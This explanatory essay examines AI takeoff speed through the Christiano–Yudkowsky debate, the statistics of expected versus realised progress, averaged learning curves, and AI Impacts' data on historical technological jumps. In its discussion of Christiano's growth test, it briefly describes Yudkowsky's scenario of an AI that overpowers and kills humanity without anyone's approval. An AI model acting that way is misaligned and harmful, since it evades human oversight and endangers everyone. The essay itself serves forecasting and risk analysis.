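# Takeoff speed and the smoothness of AI progress: what a smooth expected curve implies about actual jumps

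## The dispute over gradual and sudden AI progress

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Some researchers expect a gradual takeoff, in which each generation of systems is somewhat better than the last and the economy speeds up as people put them to use. Others expect AI to change the world rather little until one system crosses a threshold, after which the world changes radically within months or even days. Governments and AI developers would have some time to react in the gradual case and almost none in the sudden one, so which view is right affects what they should prepare for.

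Part of the dispute concerns what a smooth forecast means. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects gradual progress, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a sudden advance. In February 2022 they published one of a series of written conversations about takeoff. In the comments, a critic of Christiano wrote that claiming a smooth curve for "the subjective expected value of AI progress over time" is quite different from claiming that actual progress will be smooth.

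The critic was distinguishing the expected trajectory of AI progress from the realised one. The expected trajectory gives, for each future date, the average of the levels AI might have reached by then, weighted by their probability. The realised trajectory is the path that progress actually takes. A forecaster who is certain that a jump will come, but has no idea when, can have an expected trajectory with no jump in it, even though every path they consider possible contains one.

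The remark came out of an argument about startups. Another commenter had suggested that the few startups that beat large companies look less remarkable once one counts the many that fail, since the average return may then be ordinary. The critic did not see how this helped, because plausibly many people tried and failed to build an aeroplane before the Wright brothers succeeded. Similarly, a small group could build transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, even if the average result over many attempts is ordinary. The critic questioned how confidently Christiano's model could rule this out, but did not predict that it would happen.

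Christiano's claim is about the realised trajectory. He replied in the thread that he was predicting that the performance of AI systems "will grow relatively continuously and predictably". The critic's distinction therefore does not refute him, but it does mean that a smooth average forecast does not show that actual progress will be smooth. Showing that requires evidence about how technologies develop.

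### From Hanson to Christiano

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson compared AI to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people invented many things over decades or centuries, and each invention made others possible. Nobody can point to the day on which industrialisation happened. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it to superintelligence in anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

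Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be human brains copied into computers. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, so his version of the gradual view is now less relevant. Christiano restated that view for machine learning in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He thought the main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligent AI arrives, rather than after. By the time incredibly powerful AI exists, he argued, AI that is merely very powerful will already have changed the world a great deal. Yudkowsky read the essay on 14 September 2021 and typed out his objections as he went. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains those objections and the conversation that followed. More conversations were published over the next few months.

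Christiano argues that AI systems improve gradually on measures such as how quickly and how well they do tasks, including AI research. Anyone who can build a very capable system could usually have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that one would already have been worth a lot. He presents this as what typically happens in fields that attract a lot of money and effort, but he has put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

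Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence has a core that starts working once enough of its pieces are in place, much as human abilities surpassed those of other apes. In an exchange with Christiano, he described a sufficiently high level at which "things go whooosh". Earlier systems may contain nearly all the final technology and still have almost none of its effect.

Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was an almost critical pile that produced very little power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he objects that gradualists infer continuity in a technology's consequences from continuity in the technology itself, without justifying the step. The Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1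 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark. When it goes from 66 to 200, society is unrecognisable within the year. Someone who later found the right measure would still see a perfectly regular curve.

Both men make claims about what will actually happen, so events can count for or against them. In November 2021 Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames. He thought the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view outright as applied to current AI. The writer Gwern then estimated that the more efficient version of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, would have needed about four times as many frames to do as well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of roughly fourfold and twofold, which made another fourfold gain unsurprising.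 DeepMind soon published similar results of its own, and Yudkowsky conceded the point.

He also cautioned, rightly it seems, that even progress that comes in jumps looks smooth nearly all of the time. In that case, Christiano's forecasts will still do slightly better in most weeks, and Yudkowsky's will do much better once every year or two. A quiet week, or one apparent breakthrough that turns out to be on trend, is therefore only weak evidence that no jump is coming.

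### Measuring slowness and jumps

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano defines a slow takeoff using gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

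The four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise nearly every takeoff would count as slow, because output would also have at least doubled over the four years ending with the one-year doubling, unless the economy shrank beforehand. Let *Y*(*t*) be world output at time *t*, and let *T* be the start of the first one-year doubling. Takeoff is slow if there is some time *s* such that *s* + 4 ≤ *T* and *Y*(*s* + 4) ≥ 2*Y*(*s*).

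Yudkowsky expects the world to fail this test, but he also dislikes how it frames his position. Christiano describes a fast takeoff as economic growth that goes from 3% a year to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth stays near 5% until an AI kills everyone, and never reaches 3,000%. He expects regulators and bureaucracies to slow the adoption of useful AI, which keeps output close to trend, but an AI capable of overpowering humanity would not need their approval.

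AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence for AI forecasting, measures the size of a jump, or discontinuity, in years. It calculates how far an advance landed above the past trend, then converts that gap into years of progress at the earlier rate. If a performance score has risen by 2 points a year for decades and a new machine scores 40 points above the trend, the discontinuity is 20 years. For exponential trends, the gap is counted in doublings. If a quantity has doubled every two years and then comes out at eight times the trend, three doublings have arrived at once, and the discontinuity is six years. In a kink, the rate of progress changes suddenly but the level does not jump, so the discontinuity is zero at the moment of the change.

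Christiano's test and AI Impacts' measure can seem to conflict when applied to the same history. Suppose widely used AI systems raised world economic growth to 20% a year for four years, and then a single invention put AI decades ahead of its trend overnight. The takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test, but it would include an enormous discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure.

Progress can also be continuous and still very fast. Imagine that the growth rate of the world economy doubles every year, from 3% through 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96% to 192%. An observer who noticed the pattern early could have predicted every later figure. Yet in six years the world goes from ordinary growth to an economy that nearly triples in a year. By Christiano's test, this takeoff is slow, because output grows by a factor of 2.18 over the years of 6%, 12%, 24% and 48% growth, before any one-year doubling begins.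 Now let the growth rate quadruple every year instead, from 0.75% through 3%, 12% and 48% to 192%. The pattern is just as regular, but output grows by only 72% in the four years before the last one, so the takeoff is fast. The two cases differ in how quickly growth accelerates, and neither contains a jump.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the same point to AI that improves AI software. It describes a feedback loop that might produce extremely dangerous capabilities very suddenly, and its analysis does not rely on discontinuous jumps.

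### Fast, discontinuous, unpredictable, concentrated

People who argue about takeoff often conflate four properties. A takeoff is fast if it takes little time. It is discontinuous if some important measure jumps above its past trend in one step, and unpredictable if observers could not have forecast its course from the evidence they had beforehand. It is concentrated if one project, company or country holds the decisive systems. Yudkowsky's typical scenarios have all four properties, which is probably one reason people treat them as one, but each can occur without the others.

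A discontinuity can occur without a fast takeoff. DeepMind's AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go, as Yudkowsky notes, but the world economy carried on as before. A discontinuity can also be predictable. For example, a new bridge can cut a journey from two hours to ten minutes on an opening day known years in advance. Smooth progress, however, can be hard to predict. A commenter on the LessWrong forum essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* observes that progress made up of many small innovations may still follow no reliable trend if the pace of innovation varies a lot.

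Power could also become concentrated without a jump. If the capability of the best systems rises tenfold a year along a smooth curve, a company that is six months ahead has systems about three times as capable as its nearest rival's, though that may not be enough for dominance. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion think that people who argue about takeoff speed mostly care about concentration. This view has some merit, because a sudden takeoff would leave the outcome largely to whoever had the first system, while a gradual one would leave more of it to competition between states and companies and allow more chances to test weaker systems.

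The LessWrong essay objects to the word "slow" because listeners take it to mean that transformative AI is a long way off. Christiano's slow takeoff could well reach superintelligence earlier, because weaker AI systems would already be speeding up AI research. The essay suggests pairs such as "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Yudkowsky had earlier rejected Christiano's version of this point, that a slow takeoff means larger effects sooner. He argued that it holds only relative to the date on which superintelligence comes within reach, and that people who believe in slow takeoff usually put that date later. Other commenters doubted that any pair of adjectives would work, since one person's slow takeoff lasts more than ten years and another's more than six months. They suggested naming a start point and an end point and stating the expected time between them, which seems the most useful advice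 in the discussion.

### Smooth in what?

Whether a curve looks smooth or steep also depends on its horizontal axis. Researchers often plot AI performance against inputs, such as training computation or research effort. To predict dates, a forecaster has to plot performance against calendar time, which can produce a very different curve.

A commenter on the LessWrong essay describes how takeoff could last only a year even if performance rises smoothly with training computation. Suppose the first transformative AI needs 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations and superintelligence needs 10³⁴, a little more than three times as many. If developers increase the computation in their largest training runs by about that factor each year, superintelligence arrives one year after transformative AI. The takeoff might also begin decades from now, since that much computation could take a long time to assemble.

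Yudkowsky made a similar argument about research effort in a 2013 paper. Under Moore's law, the density of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every year and a half for a long time. He imagined researchers whose minds ran a million times faster than human ones, so that a year of thinking took them 31 seconds. Their next generation of chips would be unlikely to take another year and a half. On a naive calculation, they would do eighteen months of thinking in about 47 seconds, although other parts of the process, such as building factories, would soon become the bottleneck. The past trend held in calendar time because human researchers supplied the effort at a certain rate. Christiano agrees that AI that improves AI leads to runaway growth, but he expects AI that is mediocre at this work to come first.

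However, more research effort does not shorten the time required proportionally. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two teams that make the same discovery produce little more than one team would have. Additional researchers, human or artificial, speed up progress only to the extent that the work can be divided into different useful tasks that can be done at the same time and combined afterwards. Knowing exactly how AI performance responds to research effort is therefore not enough to predict the length of a takeoff. A forecaster would also need to know how fast the effort will grow and how much of it will be duplicated or held up by other unfinished work.

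## How averaging over unknown dates turns jumps into a smooth curve

Suppose a forecaster is certain that a single breakthrough will raise the performance of AI systems by an amount *J*, and expects no other progress. They do not know its date, *T*. By any future date *t*, progress will be *J* if the breakthrough has happened and zero if it has not. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives the expected trajectory:

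E[*X*(*t*)] = *J* × P(*T* ≤ *t*)

Here *X*(*t*) is progress by date *t*, E is the probability-weighted average, and P(*T* ≤ *t*) is the chance that the breakthrough has happened by then. The size of the jump only stretches the curve vertically. The curve's shape depends on the forecaster's beliefs about the date, so if the probability rises smoothly, expected progress does too.

For example, suppose *J* is 10 points and the forecaster thinks the breakthrough is equally likely at any time in the next 20 years. The chance that it has happened rises by 5 percentage points a year, so expected progress rises by half a point a year. Expected progress reaches 5 points after ten years, although actual progress is always either 0 or 10 points. If the forecaster thinks dates near the middle of the period are more likely, expected progress follows an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line.

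The expected trajectory jumps only if the forecaster assigns substantial probability to a single date. If they think there is a 30% chance that a company will release the breakthrough on 1 June, the curve rises by 3 points that day.

The expected curve can be smooth even if the date is already fixed. A company may have built the system and chosen the day to announce it. Its staff would then draw an expected trajectory with a sudden step, while outsiders would draw a smooth one. Both curves can be correct given what each group knows, and they differ only because the outsiders don't know the plan.

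The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the result also holds for many jumps of different sizes, even if one breakthrough makes the next more likely. It also holds for kinks, where the rate of progress changes suddenly. Suppose progress runs at 1 point a year and will switch to 3 points a year at some unknown time in the next decade, with every date equally likely. The expected rate then climbs steadily from 1 to 3 over the ten years, even though the actual rate changes all at once.

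### Two processes with the same average

Two processes could each average 1 point of progress a year. Process A makes 100 small steps a year on average, each worth 0.01 points. Process B makes one jump a decade on average, each worth 10 points. In both, the steps come at random times with a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A long wait therefore doesn't change the chance that the next step is about to come.

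Both processes have the same expected trajectory, a straight line that reaches 10 points after ten years, but their realised trajectories are very different. Over ten years, process A makes about 1,000 steps, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 32 steps. Each step is 0.01 points, so the standard deviation of total progress is only about 0.3 points. Process B makes one 10-point jump on average, with a standard deviation of one jump, so the standard deviation of its total progress is 10 points.

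After a decade, process B has a 37% chance of not having jumped, a 37% chance of having jumped once, an 18% chance of having jumped twice and an 8% chance of having jumped three or more times. Its average equals process A's because the histories with several jumps make up for those with none.

If random steps of any size *s* produce an average of 1 point a year, the standard deviation after *t* years is the square root of *s* × *t*. Average progress grows in proportion to *t*, so the relative uncertainty shrinks over time, but it takes much longer to become small when the steps are large. The standard deviation falls to a tenth of average progress after 1 year in Process A and after 1,000 years in Process B.

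Processes A and B have the same expected trajectory, but a short record of actual progress is enough to tell them apart. In its first year, process A almost certainly gains between 0.7 and 1.3 points, while process B has a 90% chance of gaining nothing.

Real technologies are harder to classify because they probably combine both kinds of progress. Suppose small steps add 0.9 points a year and a 10-point jump comes once a century on average. This process also averages 1 point a year. There is a 90% chance of no jump in a given decade, in which case the record will look almost exactly like steady progress at a slightly lower rate. The rare jumps supply only a tenth of the expected progress but account for about 99% of the variance. So jumps could make up a small share of technological progress and still be a forecaster's main source of uncertainty.

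### Medians and logarithms

Forecasters often give a median instead of an average. The median is the level with half of the probability on either side. For process B, it stays at zero until the chance of at least one jump reaches 50%, at about year 6.9. It then rises directly to 10 points and stays there until about year 16.8, when it rises to 20.

The median path therefore has steps, unlike the expected trajectory, although both summarise the same beliefs. Two people who agree about process B could appear to disagree if one published the average and the other the median. A jump is no more likely around year 6.9 than at any other time, so the median's step there does not mean that the forecaster expects a jump then.

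Many measures of AI grow by multiplication, so researchers plot their logarithms, which turn steady doubling into a straight line. A forecaster can average the possible levels and take the logarithm of the result, or average the logarithms of the levels. These two methods give different answers when the possible levels are far apart.

If process B starts at a level of 1, one jump takes it to 11 and two take it to 21. After ten years its average level is 11, which is 3.46 doublings above the start. If the forecaster instead counts the doublings in each possible history and averages those counts, the result is 2.49 doublings, which corresponds to a level of 5.6. Histories without a jump lower the second figure more than histories with several jumps raise it. For process A, both methods give 3.46 doublings because its possible levels after ten years are so close together.

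The gap can become extremely large. If each point of process B were a doubling, one jump would multiply the level by 1,024. There would be a 74% chance of at most one jump in ten years, yet the average level would be a number with 445 digits. Nearly all of that average comes from histories with around a thousand jumps in the decade, which in practice will never happen. Growth models with random innovation can have a milder form of this problem, so their average output curve may be far above anything the modeller thinks likely.

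Both ways of averaging produce a smooth curve for process B because the probabilities change smoothly, but the two curves differ in height and shape. Anyone comparing two forecasts on a logarithmic scale therefore needs to know which way each forecaster averaged.

### What a smooth expected curve rules out

An expected trajectory does put a limit on how likely large jumps are, provided that progress never reverses. Let *G* be the gain over some period. If there is a chance *p* that the gain is at least *J*, and the gain is never negative, then the average gain must be at least *p* × *J*. Rearranging this gives Markov's inequality:

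P(*G* ≥ *J*) ≤ E[*G*] / *J*

For process B, expected progress over one year is 1 point, so the chance of gaining 10 points or more cannot exceed 10%. The true chance is 9.5%. Over ten years, expected progress is 10 points and the limit is 100%, so it rules nothing out. The table gives the figures for several periods.

| Period | Average progress of B | Median progress of B | Upper limit on the chance of gaining 10 points | True chance |
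|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5 years | 5 | 0 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 years | 10 | 10 | 100% | 63% |
| 20 years | 20 | 20 | 100% | 86% |

Process A has the same limit because it has the same expected trajectory. But it has practically no chance of gaining 10 points in a year, since it would have to take a thousand steps instead of a hundred. So if the expected trajectory rises 1 point a year, the yearly chance of a 10-point jump could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%.

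The condition that progress never reverses is necessary. If a quantity has an even chance of rising by 10 points or falling by 8, its expected gain is only 1 point, but its chance of rising by 10 is 50%. The condition holds fairly well for the state of the art, the best performance of any existing system on a given measure, because a worse new system does not lower the record. It fails for economic output, which can shrink.

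The inequality is simple when a forecaster measures jumps in years of progress, as AI Impacts does. If the expected trajectory continues at the past rate, a jump worth 10 years of progress can have at most a 10% chance in any one year. A jump worth 100 years can have at most a 1% chance in a year, or 10% in a decade.

However, the limit applies to the forecaster's real expected trajectory, which may differ from a line drawn through past data. Suppose small steps have produced 1 point a year for decades, and a forecaster thinks there is also a 5% chance each year of a 100-point jump that has never happened before. Their expected progress is 6 points a year. Someone who used the old line as the expected trajectory would calculate that the jump's probability is at most 1% a year, but only because they had already assumed that such jumps contribute almost nothing.

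Christiano's critic agreed that a new kind of AI technology was unlikely to emerge in the next year, so progress over that year should be fairly predictable. But they did not think it would be very surprising if one emerged within a decade. These views are consistent. For example, a constant 5% chance each year gives about a 40% chance over ten years.

Christiano's estimates had a similar pattern. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, but rather unlikely within five. If "reasonably likely" means 50%, a constant hazard rate gives a chance of about 16% for the first five years. Christiano and the critic may still disagree about whether the new technology would bring a jump, but they seem to roughly agree on how the probability builds up over time.

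### Why forecasts change in jumps

A smooth expected trajectory describes a forecaster's beliefs on one day. As time passes, the forecaster learns whether the jump has happened and has to draw a new curve.

Suppose someone understands process B and forecasts each January how many points it will have gained by the end of its tenth year. Their first forecast is 10 points. If nothing happens in the first three years, the forecast falls by a point a year to 7, because only seven years of expected progress remain. If a jump then comes in the fourth year, the next forecast is 16, which is the 10 points already gained plus the 6 expected over the remaining six years. Each January, the expected path from then on is a smooth curve, but the jump more than doubles the forecast for year ten in a single revision.

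That revision is no evidence against the earlier forecasts, which included a jump in the fourth year at the right probability. For any consistent forecaster, small reductions in quiet years must balance the rare large increases on average. A forecaster who expects next year's forecast to be higher should already have raised this year's.

A forecaster's response to a quiet period should depend on what they believed about when a jump would come. With the constant hazard rate of process B, ten years without a jump leave the chance of one in the next year unchanged. But if the forecaster was sure that one breakthrough would come within 20 years, with every date equally likely, ten quiet years double the chance for the next year from 5% to 10%, because all the probability now falls in the remaining ten years.

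A third forecaster might be unsure of the hazard rate. Suppose they think the yearly chance of a breakthrough is equally likely to be 20% or 1%, so their estimate for the first year is 10.5%. Ten years without a breakthrough are far more likely if the lower figure is right, so after such a decade their estimate for the next year falls to about 3%. A decade without a breakthrough can therefore raise, lower or leave unchanged a forecaster's estimate for the next year, depending on their starting beliefs.

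If a company credibly announces that it will release the breakthrough in three years, forecasters revise their expected trajectories immediately instead of waiting for the release, and the new trajectories contain a jump on the release date.

A kink in an expected trajectory also reflects knowledge about a date. Suppose researchers cannot attempt 10-point breakthroughs until a large data centre opens two years from now, after which the breakthroughs come at the rate of process B. The expected trajectory is flat for two years and then rises by 1 point a year. The kink comes when the data centre opens, but the first breakthrough comes ten years after that on average, and has less than a 10% chance of coming in the first year.

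The same bend would appear if the data centre allowed process A to start. So a kink shows that the forecaster expects something to change on a particular date, but not whether the progress that follows will be steady or come in jumps. If the curve has no kink, the forecaster may expect no sudden change of pace, or may expect one without knowing when it will happen.

### Group and individual learning curves

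Psychologists have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A traditional learning curve shows the average performance of a group of people or animals at each stage of training, and it usually rises gradually. William Estes warned in 1956 that the same average curve could come from infinitely many sets of individual curves. So its shape does not show how any one individual learned.

Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, demonstrated the problem with 50 simulated learners who sorted items into two categories. Each learner completed 100 blocks of six trials, scoring close to 50% at first, the level expected from guessing, and then jumping to nearly 100% at a single block. The jump came at block 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. When Smith and Ell averaged the scores block by block, they got a gradual curve that didn't match any individual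 learner's scores.

They then realigned the scores by counting blocks from the one where each learner began a long run of at least five correct answers out of six, rather than from the start of training. The new average showed the sudden rise that every learner had gone through.

The same method revealed abrupt learning in real people. In one experiment, participants sorted striped patterns that differed in stripe width and angle. Their average accuracy rose by 40 percentage points between two successive blocks. They were right 56% of the time over the whole period before the change and 97% of the time afterwards. In a similar experiment with rectangles, accuracy rose by 38 points from one block to the next.

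Lining up the data in this way can also create a jump that is not there. The block just before the successful run cannot have a high score, or the run would have started earlier, and the first block of the run cannot have a low one. To find out how much this mattered, Smith and Ell simulated 676 combinations of true ability before and after the change, 10,000 times each. At the accuracy levels people showed, the distortion was negligible. The same check is useful well beyond psychology, because anyone who picks out the sharpest change in a noisy record and then measures it will tend to overestimate it.

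Evidence from animals is more mixed. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam reported in 2004 that individual animals in conditioning experiments often went from untrained to fully trained performance within one to ten trials. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, followed their suggestion and fitted a flexible curve to each rat's trial-by-trial responses as it learned to approach a food dispenser. The rats' responses often began only after a delay, but then increased relatively gradually. Each rat's behaviour also fitted equally well with a model in which learning builds up steadily and becomes visible once it passes a threshold. A smooth group curve is therefore compatible with gradual individual learning too.

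Whether an individual's learning looks sudden can also depend on how researchers test it. In *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) describe mice that learned to lick a spout for water after one tone and to hold back after another. On ordinary trials, where water was available, the mice improved slowly and at very different rates. On a few trials without water, mixed in among the others, they told the tones apart much earlier and at similar rates. Moore and Kuchibhotla conclude that the animals acquire the knowledge quickly but take longer to express it. They also note that averaging one animal's results over a whole session can hide a rapid improvement within it. Yearly averages of technological progress could hide a rapid advance in the same way.

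Averaging changes the shape of curves even when no individual makes a jump. Suppose one person forgets 10% of what they still remember each day and another forgets 50%. If both start with 100 items, their average falls to 70 after one day, 53 after two and about 43 after three. The average loss is 30% on the first day, 24% on the second and 19% on the third. Forgetting appears to slow down, although neither person's rate has changed, because the fast forgetter has fewer and fewer items left to lose. According to *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023), averages of exponential curves tend towards a power function, which declines more slowly. The forecaster who was unsure of the hazard rate lowered their estimate for the same mathematical reason.

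Researchers who average several training runs of one AI model face much the same problem as the psychologists, and they can solve it by looking at each run separately. A forecaster of AI progress as a whole cannot do this, because the expected trajectory is an average over possible histories, only one of which will happen. There is no group of completed histories to line up by the date of the jump.

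## Why large fields are expected to progress smoothly

Only one history of AI will happen, so anyone who claims it will be smooth needs a reason that applies to that one history. Christiano's reason is that AI is a large field. He argues that when a goal is obviously valuable, many people work on it and try many approaches.

Large fields are expected to progress smoothly partly because someone in a crowded field would probably have already used any cheap way to make a large improvement. The improvements that remain tend to be small, expensive or hard to find. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) illustrates this with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. If existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, manufacturers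 will be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much on a gun that passes the threshold. Bullet speed may then jump, but the new gun will cost so much more that its value for money hardly changes.

AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well history supports it. The argument also requires manufacturers to know about the threshold in advance. If they didn't, nobody would spend extra to reach it, and the first gun to pass it could be a bargain.

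Researchers in a large field make many contributions each year, and the unusually good ones mostly offset the disappointing ones in the total.

### Adding up many contributions

Suppose a field makes *n* independent contributions a year, each with average size μ and standard deviation σ. The total averages *n*μ. The variances of independent contributions add up, so the total has variance *n*σ² and standard deviation σ√*n*. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative variation:

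σ√*n* / *n*μ = (σ/μ) × 1/√*n*

By the law of large numbers, a field's total progress varies proportionally less when it comes from more contributions. If the standard deviation of one contribution equals its average size, the relative variation of the total is 32% for ten contributions and 3.2% for 1,000. A field with 1,000 contributions a year therefore makes almost the same progress every year, even though nobody can predict any single contribution.

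The result is much weaker if the sizes of contributions are heavy-tailed, so that a few enormous ones can account for a large part of the total. In a Pareto distribution, for example, the chance that a contribution is more than *x* times the minimum size is 1/*x*^α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is between 1 and 2, the average size is finite but the standard deviation is infinite. The typical relative distance between the total and its average then falls in proportion to 1/*n*^(1−1/α), which is one over the cube root of *n* for α = 1.5 and one over the sixth root for α = 1.2.

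The table compares the cases for *n* = 1,000. The column for similar sizes uses an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average.

| | Similar sizes | Heavy tail, α = 1.5 | Heavier tail, α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in relative variation when *n* grows a thousandfold | 32 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| Median size of the largest contribution, as a share of the average total | 0.7% | 4% | 7% |
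| Chance that one contribution exceeds 10% of the average total | Practically zero | 18% | 37% |

Even so, very large jumps remain rare. If a field makes 1,000 contributions a year, a single contribution worth ten normal years of progress comes about once in 5,200 years for α = 1.5, and about once in 540 years for α = 1.2. Field size also matters less when α is lower. Cutting the field to ten contributions a year makes a ten-year jump ten times as likely for α = 1.5, but only two and a half times as likely for α = 1.2. A short record gives a poor estimate of α because it contains few large contributions.

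The calculation also assumes that contributions are independent. AI researchers use similar chips and read the same papers, so their successes may happen at the same time. If every pair of contributions has a correlation of 0.01, the relative variation in the similar-sizes case is about 10.5% for 1,000 contributions instead of 3.2%. It never falls below 10%, however large the field becomes.

Finally, the contributions have to add up, and some may be worth almost nothing until others are in place. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model disagreements about AI risk, uses the term "missing gears" for the steps that make the rest of a system work. Its example is a computer copy of a human brain. A copy that is 99% finished presumably has far less than 99% of the abilities of a complete one. The law of large numbers gives little reason to expect smooth progress on a machine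 of this kind, even if thousands of people help to build it.

### Jumps in the historical record

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas, including bridges, ships, particle accelerators and chess programs. The researchers gathered possible examples from their own knowledge, online searches and the public, offering a bounty for suggestions. They then chose measures they could find historical data for.

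They counted jumps of more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years and 15 had at least one large jump. Twelve (32%) had a jump that was large and robust. Ten events caused all of the large, robust jumps.

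| Event | Measure | Size of jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
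| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
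| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these projects broke records for qualities that most builders of ships or guns were not mainly trying to improve. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern* as about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away in order to frighten Parisians. The gun carried a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

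This pattern extends beyond the ten events. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years' progress each. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The difference fits the crowded-field argument, since people presumably put less effort into maximising one feature than into overall performance. However, Grace lists as an open question whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into them.

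For an average trend, large robust jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points but 14% of total progress. The 14% is more relevant to transformative AI because a large jump passes many levels of performance at once, so the chance that a given level falls inside one depends on the jumps' share of progress rather than their number. If AI were like the average trend in the sample, and the level at which it becomes transformative were equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's total progress, there would be about a 14% chance of reaching that level in a large robust jump. This is consistent with Christiano's view that sudden advances happen but account for a minority of progress, and it is high enough to be worth preparing for.

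The sample was not random, though, because AI Impacts (2019) followed no formal procedure for choosing cases and actively looked for discontinuous ones. It therefore treats the frequency of jumps it found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. It may also have missed some jumps because it examined some trends only over short periods, but this bias is smaller.

The results also depend heavily on judgement. The 400-year jump for the *Great Eastern* assumes that ship sizes would otherwise have grown linearly or exponentially. British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and extending that curve instead shrinks the jump to between 11 and 13 years. Grace expects many small errors in the data, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

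Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. Only two earlier years of results were available to compare with AlexNet's.

Grace also counts 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds up, people who see a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, not a return to the old rate.

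### Nuclear weapons as an exception

Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps in the table. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which on these rounded figures is 11 doublings at once, compared with two in the previous thousand years.

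Grace suggests four features that may explain the jump. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy that was far more concentrated than chemical energy. The project to build them cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, presumably much more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time scientists realised that such weapons were possible, it was already worth trying to develop them on a huge scale. And a chain reaction works only above a critical mass of material.

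Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, although the evidence on cost is weak. That fits the argument that people spend more to reach a valuable threshold until the spending offsets much of the gain. The cost would have mattered little to a country facing these weapons, because one aircraft could destroy a city.

Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons were an exception to smooth progress. He thinks there were excellent arguments for expecting them to differ from other technologies, and that nobody has made an equally good case for AI. But physicists discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, less than seven years before the first test. A forecaster in 1930 who looked for specific reasons to expect a jump in explosives would have found very few. The lack of a strong argument today makes a jump in AI less likely, but it is limited reassurance about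 later decades.

### Long plateaus

Other researchers have described technological progress as much less smooth. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance typically improved in steps, with sharp rises after long periods without improvement.

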